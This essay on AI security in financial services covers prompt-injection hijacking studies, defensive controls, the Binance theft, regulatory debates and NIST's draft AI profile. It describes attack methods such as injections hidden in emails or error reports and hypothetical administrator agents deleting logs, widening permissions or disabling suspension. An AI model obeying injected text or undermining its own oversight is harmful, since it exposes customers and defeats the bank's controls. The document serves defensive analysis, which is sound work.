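Excessive permissions increase the harm an attack can do. The bank's agent could open every customer's file, although answering an email normally requires only one. Limits on single actions can also miss a harmful combination. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) cite an example from earlier research. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine administrative tasks, but together they make a ransomware attack. The bank's limit on single refunds had the same weakness.

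### How often hijacking succeeds

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows how much an agent's measured security depends on the attacks used to test it. CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich in which an agent receives a legitimate task and encounters data containing an instruction to do something else. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including banking,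 for which the testers had not designed them.

CAISI also measured five malicious tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Their average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 80% rate therefore implies that some tasks failed repeatedly, so repeated attempts help an attacker but do not guarantee success.

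*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later and much larger test, with models from late 2025. It was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. One attack template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

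The 81% and 0.5% figures measure different things, so the drop between them does not show that the problem is nearly solved. CAISI's figure is the success rate of its best attack, while the competition's covers every attempt by every participant, including clumsy ones. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants had advantages over a real attacker, since they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

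By autumn 2026 the best models resisted nearly all of the competition's attacks. Fewer than 1% succeeded against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to Kurakin and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind. They then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents, which wrote injections, tried them on the target model, saw its response and a score, and shared notes on what had worked. In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the injection had a harmless goal unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the injection has to make the agent log medical readings instead. Harmless goals test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, because its training to refuse dangerous acts doesn't help it resist them.

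The swarm could reliably hijack models that had seemed robust in public tests, and every target became markedly easier to hijack as the attacking model became more capable. The researchers tested the Gemini models with Google's external protections switched off, so those results do not show how well Google's finished products would resist. The swarm also received a score after each try. The bank would not give an attacker such scores, but a criminal can rent the same language model that the bank uses and practice attacks on it.

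Models also differ widely in how well they resist hijacking. Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably low resistance in Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, three open-weight models that anyone can download. According to NIST, an earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier than leading US models to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over login credentials. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own cluster to avoid depending on a supplier may therefore gain control of its infrastructure but end up with an application that is easier to hijack.

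The average attack success rate across many models remains high. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, found that attacks on agents without added defences succeeded 19.6% of the time when judged by an AI model and 15.4% when judged by a simpler automatic check. The average includes models as old as Claude 3 Haiku, so it is a poor guide to the best current ones. Testers do not always count successes the same way, as the gap between the two figures shows.

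Defences added to a model vary in effectiveness. In *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a filter that screens incoming text cut the success rate of one attack on the model Qwen3-235B from 55.43% to 12.43%. Warnings in the agent's instructions helped inconsistently and sometimes not at all. A filter can also become much less effective once attackers adapt to it. According to Kurakin and colleagues, other researchers beat twelve defences this way in 2025, raising the attack success rate from almost nothing to over 90%.

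### What the controls can and cannot prevent

Narrow permissions protect the bank even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. David C passes on a rule from a public discussion between two software developers: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent handling an email could then open only the sender's file, which would prevent the disclosure in Incident B. This works only if the bank has verified the sender, since a criminal can forge an email address.

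Applied strictly, the rule would also end automatic refunds, because customers are not authorized to refund themselves. The bank could restore them by using ordinary code in the refund tool to check the ledger for two identical charges, pay only if it finds them, and cap each customer's monthly refunds. An attacker could still misuse whatever the agent is allowed to do, for example by getting it to give a customer false advice about fees or refund two identical charges that were both correct.

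Another approach separates untrusted content from consequential actions. One model reads the email but has no tools and can only fill in a form with the account, date, amount and type of complaint. Ordinary software, or a second model that never sees the email, decides what to do with the form. A hidden instruction in the email then cannot directly reach the refund tool. Dziemian and colleagues call for such designs because training alone has not made models dependable. The separation cannot prevent false entries in the form. It also makes the agent less useful, because the form has no field for requests that nobody foresaw.

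Human approval seems to offer the surest protection for large payments, but the employee may see only the agent's summary, which a successful attack can falsify. The approval screen should therefore take the payee, the amount and the original email directly from the bank's systems and make any hidden text visible. Even then, an employee who approves hundreds of correct refunds a day may stop checking them. Approving refunds also doesn't stop the agent from disclosing confidential data in a reply. Staff would have to read every reply to catch that, and the agent would then save them little work.

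Logs let the bank reconstruct an attack and sometimes notice one being prepared. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output and every use of a tool, since attackers usually have to refine their method and failed tool requests may reveal them early. An attacker who rehearses on a rented copy of the model leaves fewer of these traces. Logs also don't block attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the records of agents' actions too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The bank therefore needs automatic alerts for simple signs, such as an agent opening a file that does not belong to the person it is answering. It must also protect the logs, because they contain customers' data.

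Adversarial testing means using people or programs to attack the application before criminals do. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents. It replayed each run from a point where an outsider could have inserted text, and added an injection written by its attack program, Shade. The report warns against comparing models closely, because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models and a run recorded on one model can behave oddly on another. Even if a model scores well, the test doesn't cover the bank's own tools and permissions, so the bank has to test the finished agent and repeat the tests after each change. Even many failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail, as CAISI showed when the attack success rate in its tests rose from 11% to 81%.

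Finally, the bank needs a way to suspend the agent, cutting off its access at once and passing its work to staff. Suspension limits the losses but cannot recall an email or, in many cases, a payment. Someone or something also has to detect the attack first. If suspension is automatic, an attacker may trigger it to shut down customer service, so the bank has to keep enough trained staff to take over.

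### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that went partly through an AI application. The main source is the exchange's own report of 3 November. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets looked for an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, overstates the importance of this step ("vibe coding" means having AI write one's software), because Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. However, the attackers still knew who worked on the wallets.

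In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding assignment to his work computer. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the assignment contained malware that his security software did not detect. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to compromise two more employees' computers. One belonged to the engineer from June and held a token (a digital key) for deploying containers. On 29 October they used the token to deploy a container and run a script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within four minutes the thieves had moved 233.46 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets, and that they then took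 other currencies. About $2.85 billion of the total had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the attack was new because the victim had an AI tool that the attackers could use. He said they needed no model for the other steps: the tampered software, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. He called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the possibility of attackers using the victim's own AI tool.

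Segal's reading fits the timeline, but the tool's exact role is unclear. The attackers may have injected instructions into it, which would be an attack on the model's behaviour, or they may have used access it already gave the second engineer, which would be ordinary misuse of a stolen account. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, a sensible precaution in either case. The theft therefore supports treating internal AI tools as privileged systems, but it is not evidence of how often prompt injection succeeds. It also shows that manual suspension may leave little time to respond. The attackers took the money nine days after reaching the two machines, but once the transfers began, staff would have had to act within minutes.

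### An agent with administrator rights

The definition of an AI application is hardest to apply when the application manages the infrastructure. Suppose the bank gives a second agent administrator rights over the rented cluster so that it can read error reports, restart machines and change network settings overnight. A loan applicant uploads a document that makes the scoring software fail, and the error report quotes the document's text. Part of that text reads like a note from an engineer asking for the management page to be opened to the internet for remote repairs. The agent opens the page, and anyone who finds it can now carry out Incident A.

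CAISI tested a similar case by giving an agent command-line access to a simulated user's computer and using an injection to make it download and run a program from an untrusted address. CAISI singled out this task for its high success rate and its serious consequences, because someone who can run a program on a machine can start many conventional attacks from there. CAISI tested a 2024 model, and a current one may resist the same injection. However, if an agent has administrator rights over a cluster, a single failure could expose every machine in it.

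Under the replacement check, the new agent is still an application, while the setting it changed belongs to the infrastructure. An infrastructure inspector would find an open management page and a log entry showing that an authorised administrator had opened it. An inspector who examined only the agent would find an odd response to an error report, and might not learn that the agent had exposed the customer records. The definition classifies both parts correctly, but the failure spread from the application to the infrastructure, so neither inspector alone would see all of it.

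An agent with administrator rights can also weaken the other controls by deleting logs, widening its own permissions and disabling the program meant to suspend it. The bank therefore has to send the logs to a system that the agent cannot alter and control suspension from a separate account. It should also require an engineer's approval, enforced by ordinary code, before anyone exposes a machine to the internet. The cloud provider is poorly placed to do this for the bank, because it receives the agent's command as a valid instruction from a customer.

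## Why regulators separate the two, and the case against

The case of the agent that opened the bank's cluster to the internet is a good reason to put one regulator in charge of a whole AI system, but some legislators have written separate rules for data centres and AI systems. Regulators usually state only part of their argument for doing so, and readers have to infer the rest from which companies the rules bind.

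| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A duty should fall on whoever can carry it out. The supplier runs the machines, and the regulated firm chooses what the service does. | Suppliers should answer for infrastructure and firms for applications. | Cloud suppliers state it in their terms. For regulators it is an inference. |
| Evidence | An auditor can compare machines with a known safe configuration. Only tests in context show how an application behaves. | The two need different proof of security, and so different rules. | Inferred |
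| Reach | One failed facility can disable many firms. One failed application usually harms only its own users. | Infrastructure needs stricter rules that look at the whole market. | Authorities state the danger of shared facilities and suppliers. The conclusion is an inference. |
| Legal competence | An authority can act only within its powers. Different authorities have powers over operators, products and financial firms. | Each authority should regulate its own part. | Authorities state the division of powers. That it justifies separate rules is an inference. |

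### Control and shared responsibility

The bank has no way to secure the cloud provider's buildings, while the provider cannot know whether $500 is a sensible limit for a refund. Cloud providers therefore write shared responsibility into their contracts, under which the provider secures what it runs and the customer secures what it puts there. The division of work depends on the kind of service the customer buys.

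| Part | Rented machines | Managed platform | Finished AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and chips | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| Operating systems | Customer | Supplier | Supplier |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Supplier |
| The customer's data, and who may use the service | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| How the model responds to hostile text | Customer, which chose the model | Unclear | Unclear |

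The bank's credit model runs on rented machines. The bank's agent is closer to the middle column, because the supplier runs the language model and the bank builds the service around it. A ready-made assistant in office software belongs in the right-hand column.

Both of the bank's incidents count against the control argument. The weak point in Incident A was infrastructure that the bank had configured. In Incident B it was an application, but the supplier had trained the model that followed the hidden text. A defender of the argument can reply that duties should follow actual control of each part, and that the contract should name the company responsible for each one. This keeps the principle that whoever can fix a problem should have to fix it, but it gives up the simple division, because responsibility is assigned part by part and the bank is responsible for some of the infrastructure.

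Even a careful list does not settle the bottom row of the table when the cloud supplier also provides the model. A contract can promise that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, and both sides can measure whether it was. A promise that the model will resist 99.5% of injected instructions would mean much less, because the rate depends on which attacks are used, as CAISI's tests showed. The supplier of a faulty operating system owes its customers a repair, but there is no agreed measure of when a model's weakness against injected instructions counts as a fault.

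Updates cause a similar problem. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the bank's earlier tests no longer cover the service its customers use. The supplier knows what it changed and the bank knows which tools the agent can call, so neither can do all the retesting alone. If the bank fine-tunes the supplier's model on the supplier's platform and the model becomes less resistant to prompt injection, the cause may be the bank's data, the supplier's training method or the combination of the two. The records needed to identify the cause may also be split, with the supplier holding the model's logs and the bank holding the refund tool's logs.

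Sometimes a firm does not know that it shares responsibility, for example when a supplier adds an AI assistant to software that a bank has rented for years. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) recommend that authorities set stronger governance expectations for such "embedded" services. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, likewise says in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that firms find it hard to keep track of where they use AI, because it appears in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and connections to other companies.

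Financial supervisors can avoid these disputes by holding the regulated firm responsible for everything. New Zealand's central bank and its Financial Markets Authority did so in October 2026, in a joint statement republished in LiveNews.co.nz's *Economy* (2026). They made firms responsible for having systems and controls to manage AI risks, and told boards to be clear about who is accountable. This makes the firm answerable to the supervisor but gives it no power to retrain a supplier's model, so the firm still needs a contract that obliges the supplier to help.

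### What an audit can prove

Anyone can check from outside whether the management page in Incident A is open to the internet, and the answer stays true until someone changes a setting. An auditor can check a whole cluster in the same way, by comparing accounts, network rules and software versions with an approved list. The bank has no equally definite standard for the agent's behaviour, so it has to test the finished service.

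A clean audit proves less than this contrast suggests, because auditors look for known weaknesses. Adrian and colleagues report that in Anthropic's internal testing, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and more than a million automated test runs had missed it. A server with either flaw could have passed every audit. ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) presumes that the financial system's digital infrastructure still contains many undiscovered flaws.

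The contrast is also overstated because much of the agent is easy to audit. An auditor can read its list of permissions and test the ordinary code that caps refunds.

One real difference remains between infrastructure and applications. When someone discovers a flaw in an operating system, its maker can repair it and an auditor can confirm that the bank has installed the repair, but prompt injection has no such repair. This advantage depends on repairing flaws before attackers exploit them, and there is now less time to do so. The ESRB's warning notes that software makers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before its discoverer publishes it, whereas AI can now turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours. A bank that receives too many urgent updates at once may have to choose between staying exposed and cutting short the tests that stop a bad update from interrupting its services.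 An annual certificate is weak evidence under those conditions, and infrastructure needs continual checking much as applications need repeated testing.

The evidence argument therefore supports two methods of inspection, one for components that behave the same way each time and another for a model's output. Inspecting an agent would require both methods, because an agent combines such components with a model. A single supervisor could use both, so the argument does not show that separate laws are needed.

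### How far a failure spreads

Regulators say most about how far a failure can spread, especially through concentration risk, the danger that many firms fail together because they depend on the same supplier or facility. Adrian and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Firms may use the same technology, so that one flaw exposes them all, or they may depend on the same provider, so that its failure interrupts them all. They see the second danger particularly where a few global companies supply both advanced AI and critical cloud services.

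Other authorities agree about the danger. The two New Zealand regulators named growing third-party and concentration risk as one of three risks from advanced AI, alongside more cyberattacks and harder governance. The foreword to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, refers to heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers. A year earlier, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) warned that banks depend on a handful of cloud companies for some critical functions that are hard or impossible to replace. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. He told financial firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits many firms or a shared technology at once, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

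Buying from several suppliers is the usual way to avoid depending on one, but it can fail without the buyer noticing. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a November 2026 paper from the Dubai Financial Services Authority and a Cambridge research initiative, warns that different direct suppliers can hide reliance on the same infrastructure, models and identity services (the systems that check who is logging in). The paper is intended for discussion and does not state the authority's policy.

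A hidden dependency can make a backup much less useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank buys AI services from two suppliers as backups for each other, and each service is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the failures are independent, both services will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each service's downtime comes from a cloud region they share, both will be down together for at least 44 hours. The bank can't tell which case applies by counting its contracts, because it has two either way.

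Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* describes major incidents in the EU's financial sector. Nearly a third, or about 1,100, began with a failure at another company, and a third had effects in more than one country. Dependence on other companies therefore already causes much of the disruption that financial firms experience. The figures offer little evidence about AI, however, and the outside companies include other financial institutions as well as technology suppliers. Shared suppliers can also fail without an attack, and cybersecurity accounted for only 10% of the incidents.

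*Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, October 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks used generative AI. According to the ESRB's July note, all the leading AI providers serving the sector have their headquarters outside the EU, except the French company Mistral. Neither finding measures market share or shows how many banks depend on the same model. Adrian and colleagues say that authorities are still at an early stage in monitoring critical dependencies, with few standard measures and uneven supervision between countries, so firms and supervisors may not know where the most important concentrations are.

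A firm can sometimes see a shared weakness but be unable to repair it. In *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December a call for European authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Patching means repairing flaws in software already in use. If a large supplier is slow to patch its software, all its customers remain exposed, however quickly they would have installed the repair.

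All this supports the premise that one infrastructure failure can disable many firms, as the loss of AWS's sites in the Gulf also suggested. The other premise, that an application usually harms only its own users, is weaker because thousands of applications can run on one model and inherit its flaws. New Zealand's central bank has said that relying on a few AI providers could increase the risk of biased, misleading or fraudulent outputs, interest.co.nz reported. Attacks can also carry over from one model to another, as the Gray Swan competition showed, so banks that choose different models may still be open to the same attack.

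Firms can also lose access to a model even when every data centre is working. The ESRB's July note reports that Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from customers, citing US export controls. Selected institutions had been using such models to look for software flaws. Similar controls on the model behind a customer-service agent would stop that agent at every bank that used it.

Defenders of the reach argument can answer that a shared model does not do the same damage everywhere. A power loss in a cloud region stops everything that runs only there, but when attackers learn to hijack a popular model, the harm at each bank depends on what that bank's agent is allowed to do. Incident B would have been a nuisance at a bank whose agent could open only the sender's file and had no refund tool. That is a good reason to regulate permissions firm by firm, but it doesn't make the model itself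 a local matter, since the firms share it whatever permissions they set.

Reach therefore depends on how many firms share a component and how easily they could replace it. A cloud region and a language model can both be widely shared and hard to replace, while a small data centre with one tenant is neither. The evidence on concentration justifies close supervision of widely shared suppliers, including model suppliers, and gives no reason to limit that supervision to infrastructure.

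It also shows the limits of what a firm can do alone. The bank can ask its direct suppliers which cloud they use, but it cannot learn how many of its competitors depend on the same one. The DFSA paper adds that defensive actions that protect one institution can worsen disruption when many institutions take them. If fifty banks hear of a new attack and switch their agents to the same backup supplier that afternoon, the backup may fail too. Only an authority that collects information from many firms could foresee this, and a single country's authority would see only part of the risk from suppliers that operate worldwide.

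### Who has the power to act

The ESRB comes closest to stating the argument from legal competence. Its warning cites three EU laws: the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial firms, the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act for manufacturers of hardware and software products, which will apply in full from December 2027. The ESRB asks authorities to respond within their respective competences. They have little choice, because a court can overturn an order that an authority had no power to give.

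The argument is close to circular as a justification for separate rules. Authorities have different powers because legislators separated them, and legislators could decide otherwise. The powers also do not follow the line between infrastructure and applications. The Cyber Resilience Act can apply to both an operating system and an application, and the ESRB points out that financial firms that put such products on the EU market will have to comply as well. A bank that publishes its own app could therefore have duties as both a financial firm and a manufacturer for the same software.

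The practical argument for keeping authorities separate has some merit. Merging them takes years, and an engineer who can judge a data centre's power supply may know nothing about credit models. Legislators can also extend an existing authority's powers without creating a new one. Under DORA, the EU's financial authorities oversee certain critical technology suppliers that are not financial firms. According to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*, they are using that role to ask major suppliers how they manage cyber risks from AI.

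The ESRB considers defence by single firms insufficient and calls for a joint response that includes AI providers, security companies and the maintainers of open-source software. Some of these parties are still beyond any financial supervisor's reach. Many maintainers are volunteers, for example, and a bank supervisor cannot make them repair a flaw by a deadline. Legal competence explains who can enforce a rule today, but it is a poor guide to what the rule should cover. The more finely legislators divide powers between authorities, the more important it is that those authorities cooperate.

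### The case for treating AI security as one problem

Attackers use whichever route is open and switch when it helps. The Binance thieves used both an internal AI tool and a deployment key, so an investigator who looked only at applications or only at infrastructure would have missed part of the attack.

Dividing the duties can also leave gaps where infrastructure and applications connect. The bank's agent needs a digital key to log in to the refund system. An infrastructure auditor confirms that the bank encrypts the stored key. An application tester confirms that the agent makes refunds correctly and refuses improper ones. Neither has a reason to check whether the same key also opens the payroll system. NCC Group's findings at financial firms suggest that such an oversight is realistic.

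In other places the duties overlap, since rules for infrastructure and rules for applications are both likely to require access control, logging and reports of serious incidents. If an attack affected both, the bank might have to describe the same events to two authorities, with different forms, deadlines and definitions of "serious", while its staff were still trying to stop it. Adrian and colleagues recommend consistent terms and reporting thresholds across the financial sector and between countries. This would reduce the paperwork even if the authorities remained separate.

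Perhaps the simplest reason to regulate the two together is the customer's position. A customer whose account details have gone to a stranger has a complaint against the bank, whichever layer failed. A supervisor who starts from the service can trace the failure through any layer. The DFSA paper similarly centres its analysis on the deployed system rather than the model, and considers what the system can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect.

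Several supervisors already work this way. APRA, Australia's supervisor of banks and insurers, describes its framework as "technology and vendor agnostic", so a bank has the same basic duties whatever technology it uses and whoever supplies it. The OCC has likewise declined to make AI a separate category of risk. *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, a summary by the Australian law firm Corrs, reports that APRA and ASIC, the country's markets regulator, believe advanced AI largely speeds up attacks and enlarges existing points of entry, without creating wholly new categories of cyber risk.

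That Australian finding supports regulating the two together less strongly than it first appears to, because it mainly concerns attackers who use AI, not attacks on a bank's own AI. The IMF note and the ESRB's warning have the same emphasis. Faster attacks on ordinary software require firms to take familiar measures sooner, but prompt injection is a different kind of problem. A general rule requiring firms to manage all technology risks covers it in principle, but an examiner who has only checked servers may not think to look for it.

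General rules also depend heavily on the firm's own judgement. A large bank can employ people who understand both clusters and language models, but a small insurer may rely on its suppliers' assurances about each. Making the insurer responsible for the whole service does not give it the means to check those assurances. It would benefit if an authority had already examined the data centre and the model, provided someone also examined how the insurer had connected them.

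The better argument for unity is therefore that one party should have a duty to look at the whole service, supported by specialists in its parts. This would allow separate technical standards for machines and models, but someone would have to combine the results of any separate inspections.

### AI that manages a data centre

Some data centres use AI to control their cooling. The software reads temperatures around the building, predicts how much heat the chips will produce, and adjusts fans, pumps and chilled water to save electricity. Google said in 2018 that it had given such software direct control of cooling in several of its data centres, where a local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out.

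If the software lets a room overheat, the servers slow down or shut off to protect their chips, and every customer with machines in the room loses service. An attacker could cause this without touching a server, by falsifying the temperature readings. If the software were an agent that also read maintenance reports, a sentence planted in a report might have the same effect. Software that allocates electrical power raises the same problem, since a wrong decision could cut off working machines.

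The replacement test gives two correct answers for the cooling software. It is infrastructure for the bank, because it would stay if the bank replaced its agent with another service on the same machines. It is an application for the data centre's operator, who could replace it and keep the building and its pumps. "Infrastructure" and "application" describe a component's relation to a particular user, so a law that treats them as fixed properties will misclassify the cooling software for either the bank or the operator.

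The arguments for separation are also weak here. The operator may control both the software and the building, so the rules would have no division of control to follow. An auditor can inspect the sensors and the emergency cut-outs, but someone also has to test how the software behaves in a heatwave or with a broken sensor. A single application can disable many firms. Authorities responsible for data centres, AI products and banks would all have reason to be interested, and each might reasonably expect another to do the testing.

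EU law already regulates some functions of this software more strictly than others. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (September 2025) concludes that such infrastructure includes data centres. On its reading, AI that monitors fire alarms is high-risk, AI that controls temperature or watches for electrical faults might be, and AI that monitors power consumption, controls the network or detects cyberattacks is not. High-risk status brings duties to manage risks, keep logs, provide human oversight and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. A program that uses the same electrical readings to save power and to spot faults could therefore be high-risk only for the second function.

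The inclusion of temperature control is debatable. Recital 55 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, describes safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm fits that description. A data centre cannot run for long without cooling, so the main cooling control arguably falls outside the description, while a separate system that only warns of overheating falls inside. On that interpretation, the warning system would face stricter rules than the software that controls the cooling.

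The law firm's distinction follows from the category's purpose, which is to prevent physical harm. A bank cares at least as much about availability. The operator can protect the chips with a simple thermostat that shuts the machines down above a set temperature and that the AI cannot override. A safety inspector could approve that arrangement, but the bank's agent would still go offline whenever the thermostat shut the machines down. To keep the service running, the operator also needs a conventional cooling control that can take over from the AI before the room reaches the shutdown temperature, and the bank needs to know that someone has tested the changeover.

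## NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI

NIST is writing two guides to AI security, and in both it treats infrastructure and applications as parts of one problem. The first, a profile, describes the results an organisation should aim for. The second, a set of control overlays, describes the safeguards that suit particular uses of AI. Both guides are voluntary and unfinished, but the drafts are detailed enough to try out on the example bank.

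### The six functions and what a profile adds

The profile builds on version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which groups security work into six functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the bank's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets security strategy and policy, and monitors them | Names the manager who answers for the cluster |
| Identify | Works out its current risks | Records that the cluster has a management page |
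| Protect | Uses safeguards | Takes the page off the public internet |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Notices a job that no engineer submitted |
| Respond | Acts on an incident it has detected | Cuts off the intruder's access |
| Recover | Restores what the incident affected | Restarts loan scoring from checked copies |

The functions divide into categories, which divide into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory describes one outcome in a sentence, such as keeping an inventory of the organisation's hardware. The framework does not prescribe how to achieve these outcomes, so a small insurer and a global bank can use the same list.

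A community profile adapts the list of 106 outcomes to circumstances that many organisations share. NIST has created profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications, among others. The AI profile is for any organisation that builds or buys AI, and for those that only need to defend against attackers who use it. Megas and colleagues, who wrote the draft, assume that the organisation already has a security programme and cover only what AI changes.

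### One focus area for the whole system

NIST published the preliminary draft of the profile on 16 December 2025. For each subcategory, the draft has one column of general advice and one for each of three focus areas: Secure (protecting the organisation's own AI), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). For example, in the subcategory on maintaining hardware, Megas and colleagues add nothing special to normal practice under Secure. Under Defend, they recommend updating the firmware and drivers of accelerators frequently so that the organisation's AI defences stay dependable. Under Thwart, they warn that attackers using AI could target poorly maintained equipment.

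Each column also has a priority rating. A 1 means high priority, which the organisation should normally address first, and a 2 means moderate priority, which comes next. A 3 means "foundational", for work that is generally important but less urgent. In the draft, NIST calls the ratings subjective and warns that a 3 does not mean low priority.

The Secure area covers AI systems, their supply chains (including data and machine-learning infrastructure), and the other systems and data they rely on. For the bank, this includes the agent, the supplier's language model, the rented cluster, the loan records and the refund software. The bank can look up how to protect model weights without first deciding whether they count as infrastructure or as part of an application.

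The five subcategories below come from the Protect (PR) and Detect (DE) functions.

| Subcategory | Chiefly about | AI-specific advice | Secure rating | Thwart rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.PS-03: maintaining hardware | Infrastructure | Regularly test, maintain and update accelerators | 3 | 1 |
| PR.IR-04: having enough capacity | Infrastructure | Plan for workloads that can need several orders of magnitude more computing; consider dedicated machines for critical services | 2 | 2 |
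| PR.AA-05: managing permissions | Application | Give AI systems their own permission rules, and give agents only the access their role requires | 1 | 1 |
| PR.DS-10: protecting data in use | Application | Assume that AI could leak any sensitive data it can reach | 1 | 3 |
| DE.CM-09: monitoring computing systems and their data | Both | Track what AI does, including any code it writes and runs, and consider watching its inputs and outputs for attacks | 1 | 2 |

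The subcategory on data in use shows an advantage of covering AI infrastructure and AI applications together, because a bank needs to protect this data in both. Infrastructure engineers protect data in use by encrypting a machine's memory. Megas and colleagues are more concerned with what the application reveals. They explain that a conventional database query returns a tightly defined set of records, whereas a system that searches by meaning is harder to confine.

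The same part of the draft generally classifies a model as being as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach while running. The bank should therefore guard the file containing the credit model's weights as carefully as the loan records used to train it. The storage engineers can't apply this rule unless someone tells them what data the model was trained on, which is a practical reason for the infrastructure and application teams to share an inventory.

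### Where the ratings can mislead

The combined Secure area still offers much more guidance on applications than on physical infrastructure. Five subcategories deal only with hardware or physical surroundings: hardware inventories, hardware maintenance, physical access, environmental threats and monitoring of the physical environment. All five have a Secure rating of 3 and the comment "standard cybersecurity practices apply". That comment is reasonable for locks and fire alarms, which work the same way whatever the servers run, but less convincing for disaster recovery, when spare accelerators may be scarce. The advice on capacity partly fills this gap.

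Maintaining software and maintaining hardware both rise from priority 3 in the Secure column to priority 1 in the Thwart column, and protecting networks from unauthorised access rises from 2 to 1. Infrastructure security becomes more urgent because attackers have AI, even when a firm's own use of AI hardly changes the work. A bank that read only the Secure column could wrongly conclude that updates to its cluster could wait.

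NIST may drop the ratings. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), commenters on the draft asked how NIST had set the ratings and why one subcategory could have three different ones. NIST considered keeping the three levels, adding a fourth, replacing them with a measure of how much AI changes each task, or removing them. In April it preferred to remove them, partly because priorities could become outdated quickly as AI develops. Removal would prevent the misreading, but it would leave a small firm with 106 outcomes and no suggested order. Measuring how much AI changes each task would have shown more clearly why hardware maintenance scored a 3 under Secure.

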